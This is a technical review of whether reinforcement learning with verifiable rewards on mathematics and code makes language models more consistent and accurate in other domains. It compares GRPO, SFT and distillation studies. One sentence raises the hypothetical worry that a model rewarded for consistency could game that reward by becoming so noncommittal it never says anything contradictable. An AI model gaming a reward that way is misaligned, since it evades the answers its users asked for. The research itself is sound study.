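# Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks make language models consistent elsewhere?

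## What consistency is, and what would count as transfer

People use large language models for forecasts, advice and moral questions as well as for facts, and the models' answers do not always fit together. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. In their worked example, which they chose because it was particularly bad, the model put the chance of a small fall at 0.40, the chance of a small rise at 0.38, and the chance of one or the other at 0.82. A stock cannot do both on the same day, so the last figure should have been 0.78 to be consistent with the first two.

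Developers now train most leading models by reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, mainly mathematics and programming. A model that gives two different answers to the same equation loses reward on at least one of them, so we have some reason to expect its answers in these subjects to become more consistent. It is harder to say whether its forecasts, preferences and moral judgments, which nobody checked during training, also become more consistent.

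### Five kinds of consistency

A model is consistent if its answers to questions related by meaning or logic agree with each other, whether or not the answers are right. The questions can be related in at least five ways.

- Between repeated attempts: Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to describe itself twenty times and got the same position every time, while a version fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible identities.
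- Between rewordings: a model that answers yes to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" should also answer yes to the same question inside a double negation, an example from Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*.
- Between logically linked questions: a model that places the Meiji emperor in modern Japan should reject the statement that the Meiji era was feudal, a case adapted from Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*.
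- Between probabilities: the chance of rain tomorrow and the chance of no rain should add up to 1.
- Between preferences: a model that picks job A over job B should still pick A after the salary for A goes up.

Coherence is stricter because it applies to a whole set of answers. A set is coherent if all the answers could belong to one possible set of beliefs or preferences. For probabilities, that means obeying the probability axioms. In the stock example, any two of the three figures are compatible, but all three together are contradictory. Andrews and Sarkar measure such contradictions by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model. A simpler test measures how far the answers depart from an identity in probability theory, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, which holds for any two events. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large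 Language Models*, report that the answers of GPT-4, now an old model, deviated systematically from zero, much as people's do.

Doing well on one of the five does not guarantee doing well on another. When Andrews and Sarkar ran each question five times on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 95 percent of the answers were identical across all five runs. The probabilities still didn't add up, and averaging the runs helped only a little because the answers barely varied.

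Not every change of answer is a failure. Graham and colleagues give two other explanations. A question may be ambiguous, so the model interprets it differently on different attempts. Or the model may be indifferent between the options but forced to choose one. They cite an experiment that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save, and a follow-up in which other researchers added a neutral option. GPT-4o took the neutral option in every comparison, so some of what had looked like unstable preference may have been indifference. Their own test for repeated attempts therefore counts two answers as incompatible only if no single agent could sincerely endorse both, and it uses short, clear questions that are either high-stakes or easy to settle.

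### Consistent and wrong

Consistent answers need not be true. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent tomorrow is perfectly coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar note, but useless. A model that always picks the first option on a list will give the same answer each time the question is repeated, but its answer will change when a different option is listed first.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give the distinction a formula. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

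error = bias² + variance

Bias is the steady part of the error, such as a tendency to pick the same wrong option each time. Variance is the scatter between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when a model's mistakes never change, to 1, when they are all scatter. Because it is a ratio, a higher score doesn't always mean more scatter. Suppose one model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance. Its error-incoherence is 0.25. A more accurate model with an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance, scores 0.80, even though its answers scatter less.

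The opposite combination, accurate and inconsistent, also occurs. Gu and Chen wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. Without extended reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9 percent of the original questions right, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3 percent of them. (The second figure is a blend. A model that was wrong in the same way on all five versions would be consistent in the sense defined above, and Gu and Chen's score would count it as a failure.)

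### How the training works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then develop it further, mostly using a few methods.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect questions with example answers and adjust the model to make each token of those answers more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an SFT stage with 776,000 examples, each a problem paired with a worked solution. Distillation also trains a model to imitate, but a stronger model supplies the target, either as finished text or as the probabilities it assigns to each token. DeepSeek used distillation to make several small reasoning models from its large one, R1.

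Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers it samples itself, rather than on supplied answers to imitate. An automatic check identifies the correct ones, and training makes those more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how well people would like them. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function. For the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the check on a mathematics problem compares the final answer, written in a required format, with the known solution. The check on a programming problem runs the code against test cases.

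The checks yield scores, and an algorithm has to turn the scores into changes to the model. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. One step of it, with the settings from *DeepSeek-R1*, goes as follows. The system takes 32 questions and samples 16 answers to each. Say that 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct, and leave aside the separate reward, equal in weight, that DeepSeek pays for following the required layout. The correct answers score 1 and the others 0, which gives a group average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each answer then receives an "advantage":

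advantage = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

That comes to about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct answers, including the reasoning, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones. To keep the step small, the training method caps how much any one update can gain from shifting an answer's probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

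If only 1 answer in 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also omits the critic, a second network that older methods use to estimate how well an answer is going. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) estimates that this roughly halves the memory and computation needed.

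GRPO and RLVR are different, though people often mention them together. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, scored answers with a learned reward model. GRPO compares answers to the same question, never answers to related questions. Pres and colleagues criticise such "pointwise" objectives for this.

### Rewarded and unrewarded domains

A rewarded domain is a kind of task for which the model received rewards during training, such as competition mathematics. Any other kind of task is an unrewarded domain. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* states that the headline results of RLVR are in mathematics and code because answers there can be checked almost unambiguously.

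Which domains are rewarded depends on the training run, though, and the range has been widening. *Combinatorial Synthesis* (2026) cites work that extends the method to medicine and science by scoring answers against a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to forecasting, so forecasting is a rewarded domain for the models trained that way. The same paper notes that the methods of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI are proprietary and their details are not public. Outsiders can therefore only guess whether a model from one of those companies was rewarded on, for example, moral dilemmas.

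What a gain in consistency shows depends on whether the unrewarded domain has right answers. Law and history mostly do. If training on mathematics also makes a model better at legal questions, its legal answers will become more consistent simply because more of them are correct, and correct answers cannot contradict each other. That would be transfer of accuracy, with consistency as a by-product. Questions of taste and moral dilemmas have no agreed answers. If a model's replies to them become more consistent after training on mathematics, better accuracy cannot be the reason, so the case for a general effect on consistency is much stronger. Forecasts fall in between because the event will either happen or not, but nobody has the correct probability to check against when the question is asked.

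### What would count as transfer

Transfer is a change that training causes outside the training domain. Causation is the hard part to show, and the available evidence for it varies widely in strength.

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing one model before and after training. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained three copies of one small model with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on code, and one on knowledge-intensive questions from other subjects. The starting model, algorithm and settings were the same for all three, so any difference between a copy and the original must come from the training, and any difference between copies must come from the kind of data. The study measured accuracy, but the same design would work equally well for consistency. Its one weakness is that the starting model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1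 and so had already learned from the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment can therefore show only what further reinforcement learning adds.

Most of the evidence compares different released models. Hu and colleagues also did this, with 18 open models and the models they came from, and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) covers more than 20. Such surveys show how models in actual use behave, across many more training recipes than any one laboratory could run. They are poor at explaining that behavior, because released models often mix training domains and differ in data, algorithm and settings all at once. Even within one company's pipeline, the effects of each stage can be hard to separate. DeepSeek-R1 went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, more supervised fine-tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning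 that included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. If R1 turned out more consistent than its base model, any of those stages might be responsible. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning alone, is a far better test.

The remaining approach is to switch a finished model's thinking mode on and off. In this mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gu and Chen did this with GPT-5.4-mini, which got all five versions of a question right 60.3 percent of the time with thinking off and 85.4 percent with it on. The difference measures the effect of extra computation while answering, not the effect of training, because no training took place between the two conditions.

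The two are still related, because reinforcement learning taught models to use that computation. R1-Zero was rewarded only for correct final answers and the required layout, but during training its responses grew steadily longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its average score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the same run. The longer responses also complicate the before-and-after test. A trained model may answer more consistently only because it now writes a thousand tokens of reasoning where it used to write fifty. To find out whether anything else has changed, an experimenter has to hold the amount of reasoning fixed.

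Even a clean before-and-after test can mislead if the scoring favours one of the two models. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) used multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science to compare four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each made up of a base model and its successor after RLVR. Scoring programs usually search a model's text for its answer, often for a letter inside a special box that mathematics training encourages. On one question both models correctly answered B, but the base model wrote it in a sentence and the trained model put it in the box, so a program that read only boxes marked the base model wrong. With scoring programs copied from public code, the trained models gained an average of 22.5 points over the base models across the four pairs. When Lyu scored the same outputs with a program that accepted either form, the gain was 4.0 points. Pooled over all the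 comparisons, 82 percent of the gain disappeared.

The figure doesn't apply to published results in general. Lyu chose to pair box-reading programs with these particular tests, and in a 32-billion-parameter pair of models trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. But studies of consistency have the same problem. If a program finds the answer in one reply and misses it in the next, it may record a false disagreement. A model that has only learned to write its answers in the expected place will then look more consistent than before.

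## How rewarding single answers changes consistency within mathematics

Models trained with RLVR tend to become more consistent about mathematics, even though the training never compares their answers across related problems. Some of the reasons for this apply only where answers can be checked, which matters for whether the consistency extends beyond mathematics.

### Scoring one answer at a time

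Pres and colleagues write out the two main training objectives. For supervised fine-tuning on pairs of a question x and an example answer y, the goal is to

maximize the sum, over all pairs, of log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. For RLVR, where ŷ is an answer that the model samples itself, the goal is to

maximize the sum, over all questions, of the expected reward(x, ŷ)

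Both objectives are pointwise, meaning each term in the sum contains one question and one answer. Suppose two models each face 100 problems in two wordings. Model A solves 50 problems in both wordings and gives the same wrong answer to both wordings of the other 50. Model B solves every problem in one wording and fails it in the other. Both models get 100 of 200 answers right and earn the same reward, even though only A is consistent across wordings.

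To tell them apart, Pres and colleagues add a function φ that scores related answers together, for instance 0 if two answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. The combined goal is then

maximize (pointwise objective) + λ × (expected φ)

where λ sets how much consistency counts. With λ at 0.2 and the pointwise part measured as the share of correct answers, model A scores 0.5 and model B scores 0.3. The pointwise part has to stay, because a model could satisfy φ alone by answering "7" to everything. Pres and colleagues worry about a subtler version of this, a model so noncommittal that it never says anything it could contradict. (Developers have tried rewarding agreement directly, with mixed effects.)

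They argue only that pointwise training doesn't require consistency, and they concede that general consistency may emerge at scale if the process behind the data is regular enough, the model is expressive enough and the training data cover enough cases. They doubt that the data will cover enough cases, since developers have nearly used up the easily available text and the inconsistencies persist. That objection is weaker in mathematics, where a program can generate new problems and their answers.

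### The floor that accuracy puts under consistency

Correct answers cannot contradict each other, so a model that is right often enough has to be consistent. Say a model faces k related questions and gets them wrong with probabilities e₁, e₂ and so on up to eₖ. The chance that it gets at least one wrong can't be larger than the sum of those probabilities, which gives

chance that all k answers are right ≥ 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ)

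If a model has a 2 percent error rate on each of five versions of a question, it answers all five correctly between 90 and 98 percent of the time. The figure is lowest when it never gets more than one version of the same question wrong, and highest when it always gets either all five right or all five wrong.

The floor on consistency drops quickly as errors increase, reaching zero at 20 percent error on each of five versions. It also depends on the error rate for every version, including the awkward ones. Gu and Chen's results for GPT-5.4-mini without extended reasoning imply, by the same formula, an average error rate of at least 9.6 percent on the four reformulations, compared with 1.1 percent on the original questions. The formula gives no floor for questions without right answers.

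Released models fit the pattern. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 answered 80.6 percent of a set of mathematics questions correctly in their original wording and had a mismatch rate of 12.7 percent under paraphrase. GPT-4.1 answered 94.0 percent correctly and had a mismatch rate of 3.1 percent. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of their training lowered the mismatch rate.

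There is also a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to help most with the versions a model handles worst. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied what happens when the prompt assigns the model a persona, such as a mathematical expert or a kindergartener. Let μ be the model's accuracy under some persona before training. If training includes that persona and reaches its theoretical optimum, the new accuracy is

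wμ / (wμ + 1 − μ)

where w is the factor by which training multiplies the weight of a correct answer relative to a wrong one. (It is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker.) Take w = 10. A persona with 50 percent accuracy rises to 91 percent and one with 30 percent rises to 81 percent, so the worse persona goes from 60 percent of the better one's accuracy to 89 percent. No term in the objective compares the two. They converge because both are approaching the same ceiling. A persona under which the model is never right stays at zero, and the result doesn't cover personas that were absent from training.

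### Fewer answers, including wrong ones

Training can also make a model more consistent by concentrating its probability on fewer answers. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured this on a synthetic task in which the model filters and transforms a range of whole numbers, then reports a count, a sum or a similar result. Chaudhry used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, separately on three sets of at most 100 problems each. A single sampled attempt was right 42.5 percent of the time before training and 70.1 to 77.1 percent afterwards, depending on the training set. But training did not expand the range of problems the model could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98.0 percent at least once, and the trained models solved 95.7 to 96.7 percent.

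Those averages alone show that repeated attempts agreed on the right answer more often. At 42.5 percent average accuracy, two attempts at the same problem are both right at most 42.5 percent of the time, which would happen if the model always solved some problems and never solved the others. At 70.1 percent, both are right at least 49 percent of the time, because the minimum is the square of the average accuracy.

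Part of what looked like unreliability was a failure to finish with a readable answer. Chaudhry ran a control that rewarded the model for stating any final answer within the length limit, right or wrong, and the accuracy of sampled attempts still rose to 60.3 percent, more than half of the gain. The rest of the gain seems to be real. When the model always took its most probable next token, accuracy rose from 67.3 percent to between 74.3 and 78.8 after GRPO, but fell to 63.7 in the format control, which was a single run.

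Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, found something similar on standard benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained by RLVR on 3,000 mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 71.0 to 76.2 percent, while the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 attempts fell from 81.2 to 80.2 percent. Majority-vote accuracy measures whether the most common answer is right, not how common it is. If a model always gave the same answer to a problem, the two accuracies would be identical, and here the gap between them shrank from 10.2 points to 4.0. That is what one would expect if attempts agreed more often while the most common answers stayed about as accurate as before. Lee and colleagues instead take the fall in majority-vote accuracy as a sign that RLVR makes reasoning brittle, with more samples producing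 more conflict, but the results fit greater agreement at least as well. On two harder sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, majority-vote accuracy rose by 4.5 and 3.3 points.

Concentrating probability on the model's most likely answer does not help when that answer is wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from a question if all the sampled answers fail, so training can leave a confident mistake in place. It may even strengthen the mistake. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), lowering the probability of a sampled wrong answer can raise the probability of the correct one, but the model's most likely answer gains the most. RLVR therefore tends to reinforce the starting model's most likely answer, even if it is wrong, when correct solutions start out improbable.

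Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model fails a problem four times, answering "12" three times and "15" once, half of the pairs match. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on five benchmarks with thinking mode on and off, with eight attempts per problem. Wrong answers matched more often with thinking on in all ten comparisons. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Althoubi then kept only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, and the effect held in all nine comparisons with enough data. It therefore doesn't come from the harder mix of problems that a better model still fails.

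This test examined thinking mode, not training, so it makes it plausible that errors become more consistent after RLVR but doesn't demonstrate it. Errors also became rarer, with the share of problems on which the model was right in fewer than half its attempts falling from 36.9 to 13.6 percent on average. Because the remaining errors are more consistent, asking the model again is a worse way for a user to catch them.

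### One hundred competition problems, three ways

All of these results concern repeated attempts at the same wording. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made three paraphrases of each of 100 problems from American competitions (60 from AIME 2025 and 2026, and 40 from the easier AMC 2023) and sampled 16 answers to every paraphrase. They counted a problem as solved under all three paraphrases if each got at least one correct answer.

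| Model | Base | After SFT by Li and colleagues | Developer's released version | Final training of released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 58% | 84% | Distillation |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 65% | 87% | Distillation |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 5% | 21% | 20% | GRPO |

Alibaba used reinforcement learning on its largest Qwen3 models, but trained the released 4B and 8B models by distillation from the larger ones. The smaller models first imitated finished answers, then wrote their own and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities. They received no reward for correct answers, so reinforcement learning did not directly produce the jump to 84 and 87 percent, though the larger models may have passed on some of their consistency.

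DeepSeek-Math-7B, the only released version in the table that went through reinforcement learning, did no better than the SFT version; the two differed by one problem in 100. This is weak evidence against an effect of RLVR. DeepSeek started its GRPO run from its own SFT model, which Li and colleagues did not test, so the 21 and 20 percent do not compare the same model before and after the run. According to *DeepSeekMath*, but not Li and colleagues, the reward came from a learned model. If so, the run was not RLVR in the strict sense. The model is also weak by current standards. It solved 9.7 percent of the original problems on a single attempt, which is far too few for its accuracy to guarantee any minimum level of consistency.

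The test is also lenient. A model that is right on one attempt in ten has an 81 percent chance of at least one success in 16 tries, and so a 54 percent chance of passing all three paraphrases. As a control, Li and colleagues split 48 attempts at the original wording into three batches of 16 and scored the batches as if they were paraphrases. The same pattern appeared, with large gains for the Qwen3 models and none for GRPO over SFT. The table therefore reflects, in large part, how often a model solves a problem at all, whether or not the wording changes.

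The share of the 48 attempts that gave the most common answer is a closer measure of agreement. For Qwen3-4B, this share rose from 19.6 percent in the base model to 36.7 percent after SFT and 70.1 percent in the released version. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, it was 11.4 percent after SFT and 10.5 percent in the GRPO version, although the average number of different answers per problem fell from 28.6 to 9.8. Li and colleagues conclude that GRPO removed rarer answers without making the most common one more frequent. This is possible, but the roughly ten remaining answers would have to be almost equally common. More likely, many attempts ended without an answer that the scoring program could find.

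### The same model before and after

A direct test would measure how often a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, both before and after RLVR on mathematics. The closest experiments each differ from this in some way.

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) changed the numbers in competition problems but kept the wording. In one example, two cyclists ride towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, and their speeds vary between versions. The strict score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version, of which there are up to five. The loose score is the model's average accuracy over the versions. On AMC 2023 problems, the two scores changed as follows between a base model and a model that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning.

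| Base model → trained model | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 27.4 → 85.7% | 3.1 → 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → Oat-Zero-7B | 22.7 → 54.4% | 2.0 → 36.8% |

DAPO-Qwen-32B averaged 85.7 percent accuracy across five versions of each problem. A model with that average could solve as few as 28.5 percent of the problems in all five versions, but DAPO-Qwen-32B solved 69.8 percent. Its errors must cluster on particular problems, so that it mostly solves a problem in every version or has trouble with several of them. Oat-Zero-7B averaged 54.4 percent, low enough that it could have failed at least one version of every problem, yet it solved all five versions of more than a third of them.

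Yao and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion because the trained models score much lower on the strict test than on the original problems. DAPO-Qwen-32B fell from 92.3 to 69.8 percent, a drop they attribute partly to memorized benchmark problems. But some drop is inevitable when a model must be right five times instead of once, and the base model fell much further in proportion, from 33.4 to 3.1 percent. The loose score is a fairer test of memorization. On that score, the trained 32B model lost 7 percent of its original score, while its base model lost 18 percent.

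The 7B gain should be discounted because some of it may reflect learning the prompt format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that common prompt templates probably understate the starting accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that much of its apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from adapting to the template. A model that gets the format wrong on one version in five fails the strict test even if it can do the mathematics.

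The closest experiment on changes of wording uses calculations of cause and effect, such as how much more likely an outcome would have been under a different treatment. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model a short round of SFT, then trained copies of it on 3,500 such questions, some by further SFT and some by reinforcement learning with an automatic check. They tested the copies on standard questions and on a set that another model had rephrased. The two copies trained by reinforcement learning on their own sampled answers averaged 92.8 percent on the standard questions and 85.7 percent on the rephrased ones. The SFT copy scored 70.2 percent and 62.2 percent.

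Rephrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount under both methods, 7 points and 8, so reinforcement learning did not make the model noticeably less sensitive to wording. It did make the model more accurate, which raised the minimum share of questions that the model must have answered correctly in both versions. If the two sets match question for question, that minimum is 78 percent for the copies trained by reinforcement learning and 32 percent for those trained by SFT. The true shares could be a good deal higher, because Chen and colleagues report accuracy on each set but not agreement between pairs.

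Oh and colleagues ran the best-matched comparison of RLVR with SFT, although they varied the persona in the prompt rather than the question. They trained copies of one model on grade-school mathematics with either RLVR or SFT, using matched budgets, and tested them on MATH-500. Their stability score is a model's accuracy under its worst persona divided by its accuracy under its best, so a score of 1 means the persona makes no difference.

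| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst persona | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.5% | 28.6% | 0.619 |
| SFT | 34.6% | 30.3% | 0.805 |
| RLVR | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.675 |
| RLVR with personas in the training prompts | 47.1% | 41.0% | 0.818 |

Ordinary RLVR improved stability only a little. SFT improved it far more, but mainly by making the model worse under the personas where it had done better, so consistency again rose without quality improving. The method in the last row used the same reward on single answers as ordinary RLVR, with no term for agreement between personas. Oh and colleagues only added a randomly chosen persona to each training prompt, from a set that did not overlap with the test personas. Stability rose from 0.675 to 0.818 with no loss of accuracy. This fits Pres and colleagues' concession that a pointwise reward can produce consistency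 across a kind of variation when the training data cover it.

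## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared outside the training domain

The studies in this section measure accuracy, and none of them checks whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Accuracy is relevant because models become more consistent about mathematics partly by answering correctly more often, and that part of the gain can only carry over to subjects where their accuracy also improves. If RLVR on mathematics leaves a model no better at law, we have no reason to expect its legal answers to become more consistent, unless the training affects consistency in some other way.

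Most researchers have studied this question by comparing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning. A popular summary is that SFT makes a model memorize its examples, while reinforcement learning makes it learn something more general. Other groups have reproduced the results behind that summary, but also found that the results depend heavily on which examples the SFT models were trained on and for how long.

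### Changing the rules of a game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In the first, a card game called GeneralPoints, the model is given four playing cards and has to combine their values to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For a hand of king, 5, 4 and 2, the formula 5 × 2 + 10 + 4 makes 24 under the training rule. Under the test rule, 13 replaces 10 and the same formula makes 27, so a correct answer is instead 13 + 5 + 4 + 2. Every prompt included the rule that applied.

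In the other task, V-IRL, the model navigates city streets by following written instructions. It chose its moves from compass directions such as "northeast" in training, and from relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test.

Chu and colleagues began every run with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives scores under the changed rule, measured as the share of hands solved for GeneralPoints and the share of correct single steps for V-IRL.

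| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning raised scores by 3 to 11 points, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) nearly eliminated a navigation skill that the starting model had. The results were similar when the visual input changed. After training on black cards only, reinforcement learning raised the score on red cards from 23.6 to 41.2 percent, while SFT lowered it to 13.7 percent.

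A model can score low on this test and still be consistent. If it counts every king as 10 regardless of the prompt, it may give the same answer every time, but it is ignoring a change that should alter the answer.

Chu and colleagues also found limits to reinforcement learning. Much of the gain depended on letting the model revise its answers after an automatic checker had commented on them. With up to ten rounds of checking, the score under the unseen card rule rose by 5.99 points, but with a single round it rose by only 0.48. Reinforcement learning failed completely when they skipped the initial SFT, because the model rambled and its answers earned no reward. It also failed to undo the damage from far too much SFT.

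Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reran the card game and tested the model at many points during SFT. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) The score under the unseen rule peaked early, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for the Llama model, then declined while the model kept improving under the training rule. Subsequent reinforcement learning recovered lost performance but never exceeded the early peak. Chu and colleagues had therefore compared reinforcement learning with an SFT model whose score under the unseen rule had already fallen from its peak.

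Stopping at the peak is hard because neither the training loss nor the usual test loss shows where it is. Jin and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as an automatic repair that saves the developer from finding the peak. The repair worked only on models that were right about 40 to 80 percent of the time under the training rule. Outside that range, the rewards were too lopsided for stable learning.

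Jin and colleagues also point out that the two objectives treat alternative solutions differently. Many hands have more than one solution. For the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7, a training example might give (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. The formula 4 + 10 × (7 − 5) is just as correct, but SFT pushes the model away from it because it doesn't match the example token by token. Reinforcement learning rewards both. A developer could narrow this difference by giving the SFT model several solutions to each problem, and doing so matters a good deal.

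### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues tested models on new subjects, a larger change than a new rule for the same card game. They used three groups of tests: mathematics; "other reasoning", which covered code, graduate-level science, planning and medical questions; and "non-reasoning", which covered conversation, following instructions, common sense about time, and spotting made-up information.

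To compare models that started from different levels, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. For each group of tests they first compute an average relative gain:

gain = average, over the tests, of (score after training − score before) / score before

The index for a group outside mathematics is then

transferability index = 100 × (gain in that group) / (gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means the average relative gain outside mathematics was half the gain within it. A negative index means a model improved at mathematics but got worse elsewhere.

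Across more than 20 released models, those trained by reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than those trained by SFT, which often had negative indices on the non-reasoning tests. The indices varied less regularly with model size or model family.

Because the released models also differed in their training data, Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base, with about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. Two other copies learned by SFT from correct solutions that the larger Qwen3-32B had written, in one case with long reasoning and in the other without. The table shows the average score in each group, worked out from the individual test scores. (For the reinforcement learning model, the paper prints an "other reasoning" average of 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

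| Training of Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning came out ahead in all three groups, and on the non-reasoning tests it was the only method that didn't do harm.

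The index is a poor guide to the middle group. Applied to the published scores, the formula gives 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for SFT with long reasoning, whereas the paper reports 79.6 and 68.6. The recalculated figures would make SFT marginally better at transfer. One planning test, ACPBench, inflates both. The base model scored only 10.7 on it and all three trained models scored between 65 and 70, a relative gain of more than 500 percent that outweighs the other tests. Without ACPBench, the index drops to 15 for reinforcement learning and to about zero for SFT with long reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved science, code and medical answers, but by much less in relative terms than it improved mathematics. The SFT model without long reasoning has an index of 742 because it gained so little in mathematics that the formula divides by a very small number.

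The non-reasoning scores also need careful interpretation. On HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a text contains made-up information, the SFT model with long reasoning scored 2.3 percent, down from 35.7. A model that guessed would be right about half the time, so losing the ability to judge would hardly explain such a low score. More likely, the model no longer gave its answers in a form that the scoring program could read, the same problem that Lyu found in comparisons of RLVR models. Failing to answer in the expected form is a real defect, but it is different from forgetting and probably easier to fix.

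Huan and colleagues also measured how far each model had moved from the base model using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token and grows as those probabilities diverge. On instruction-following prompts, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after SFT without long reasoning. When one prompt asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting, reinforcement learning changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the reply and SFT changed 158, including many cases of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in the working of a mathematics problem.

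*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes a similar contrast in models' features, which are internal patterns that respond to particular kinds of content. SFT quickly added highly specialized features, while reinforcement learning mostly kept those of the base model. Disabling a small set of features made the reinforcement learning model worse, and amplifying the same features in the base model improved it on tasks outside the training data.

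### Where the gains stop

Hu and colleagues found much less transfer from reinforcement learning. Across their 18 released models, accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains each model was trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results outside the training domains varied widely, with three models losing more than 20 points and one gaining 24. Without those four, the average change outside the training domains was −0.3 points, so the typical model is better described as showing no gain than as showing a loss. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domain.

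Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics tests and 5.82 on code tests. But they lost 0.27 points on the tests that Hu and colleagues call knowledge-intensive, which cover law, finance, medicine and checking facts against tables.

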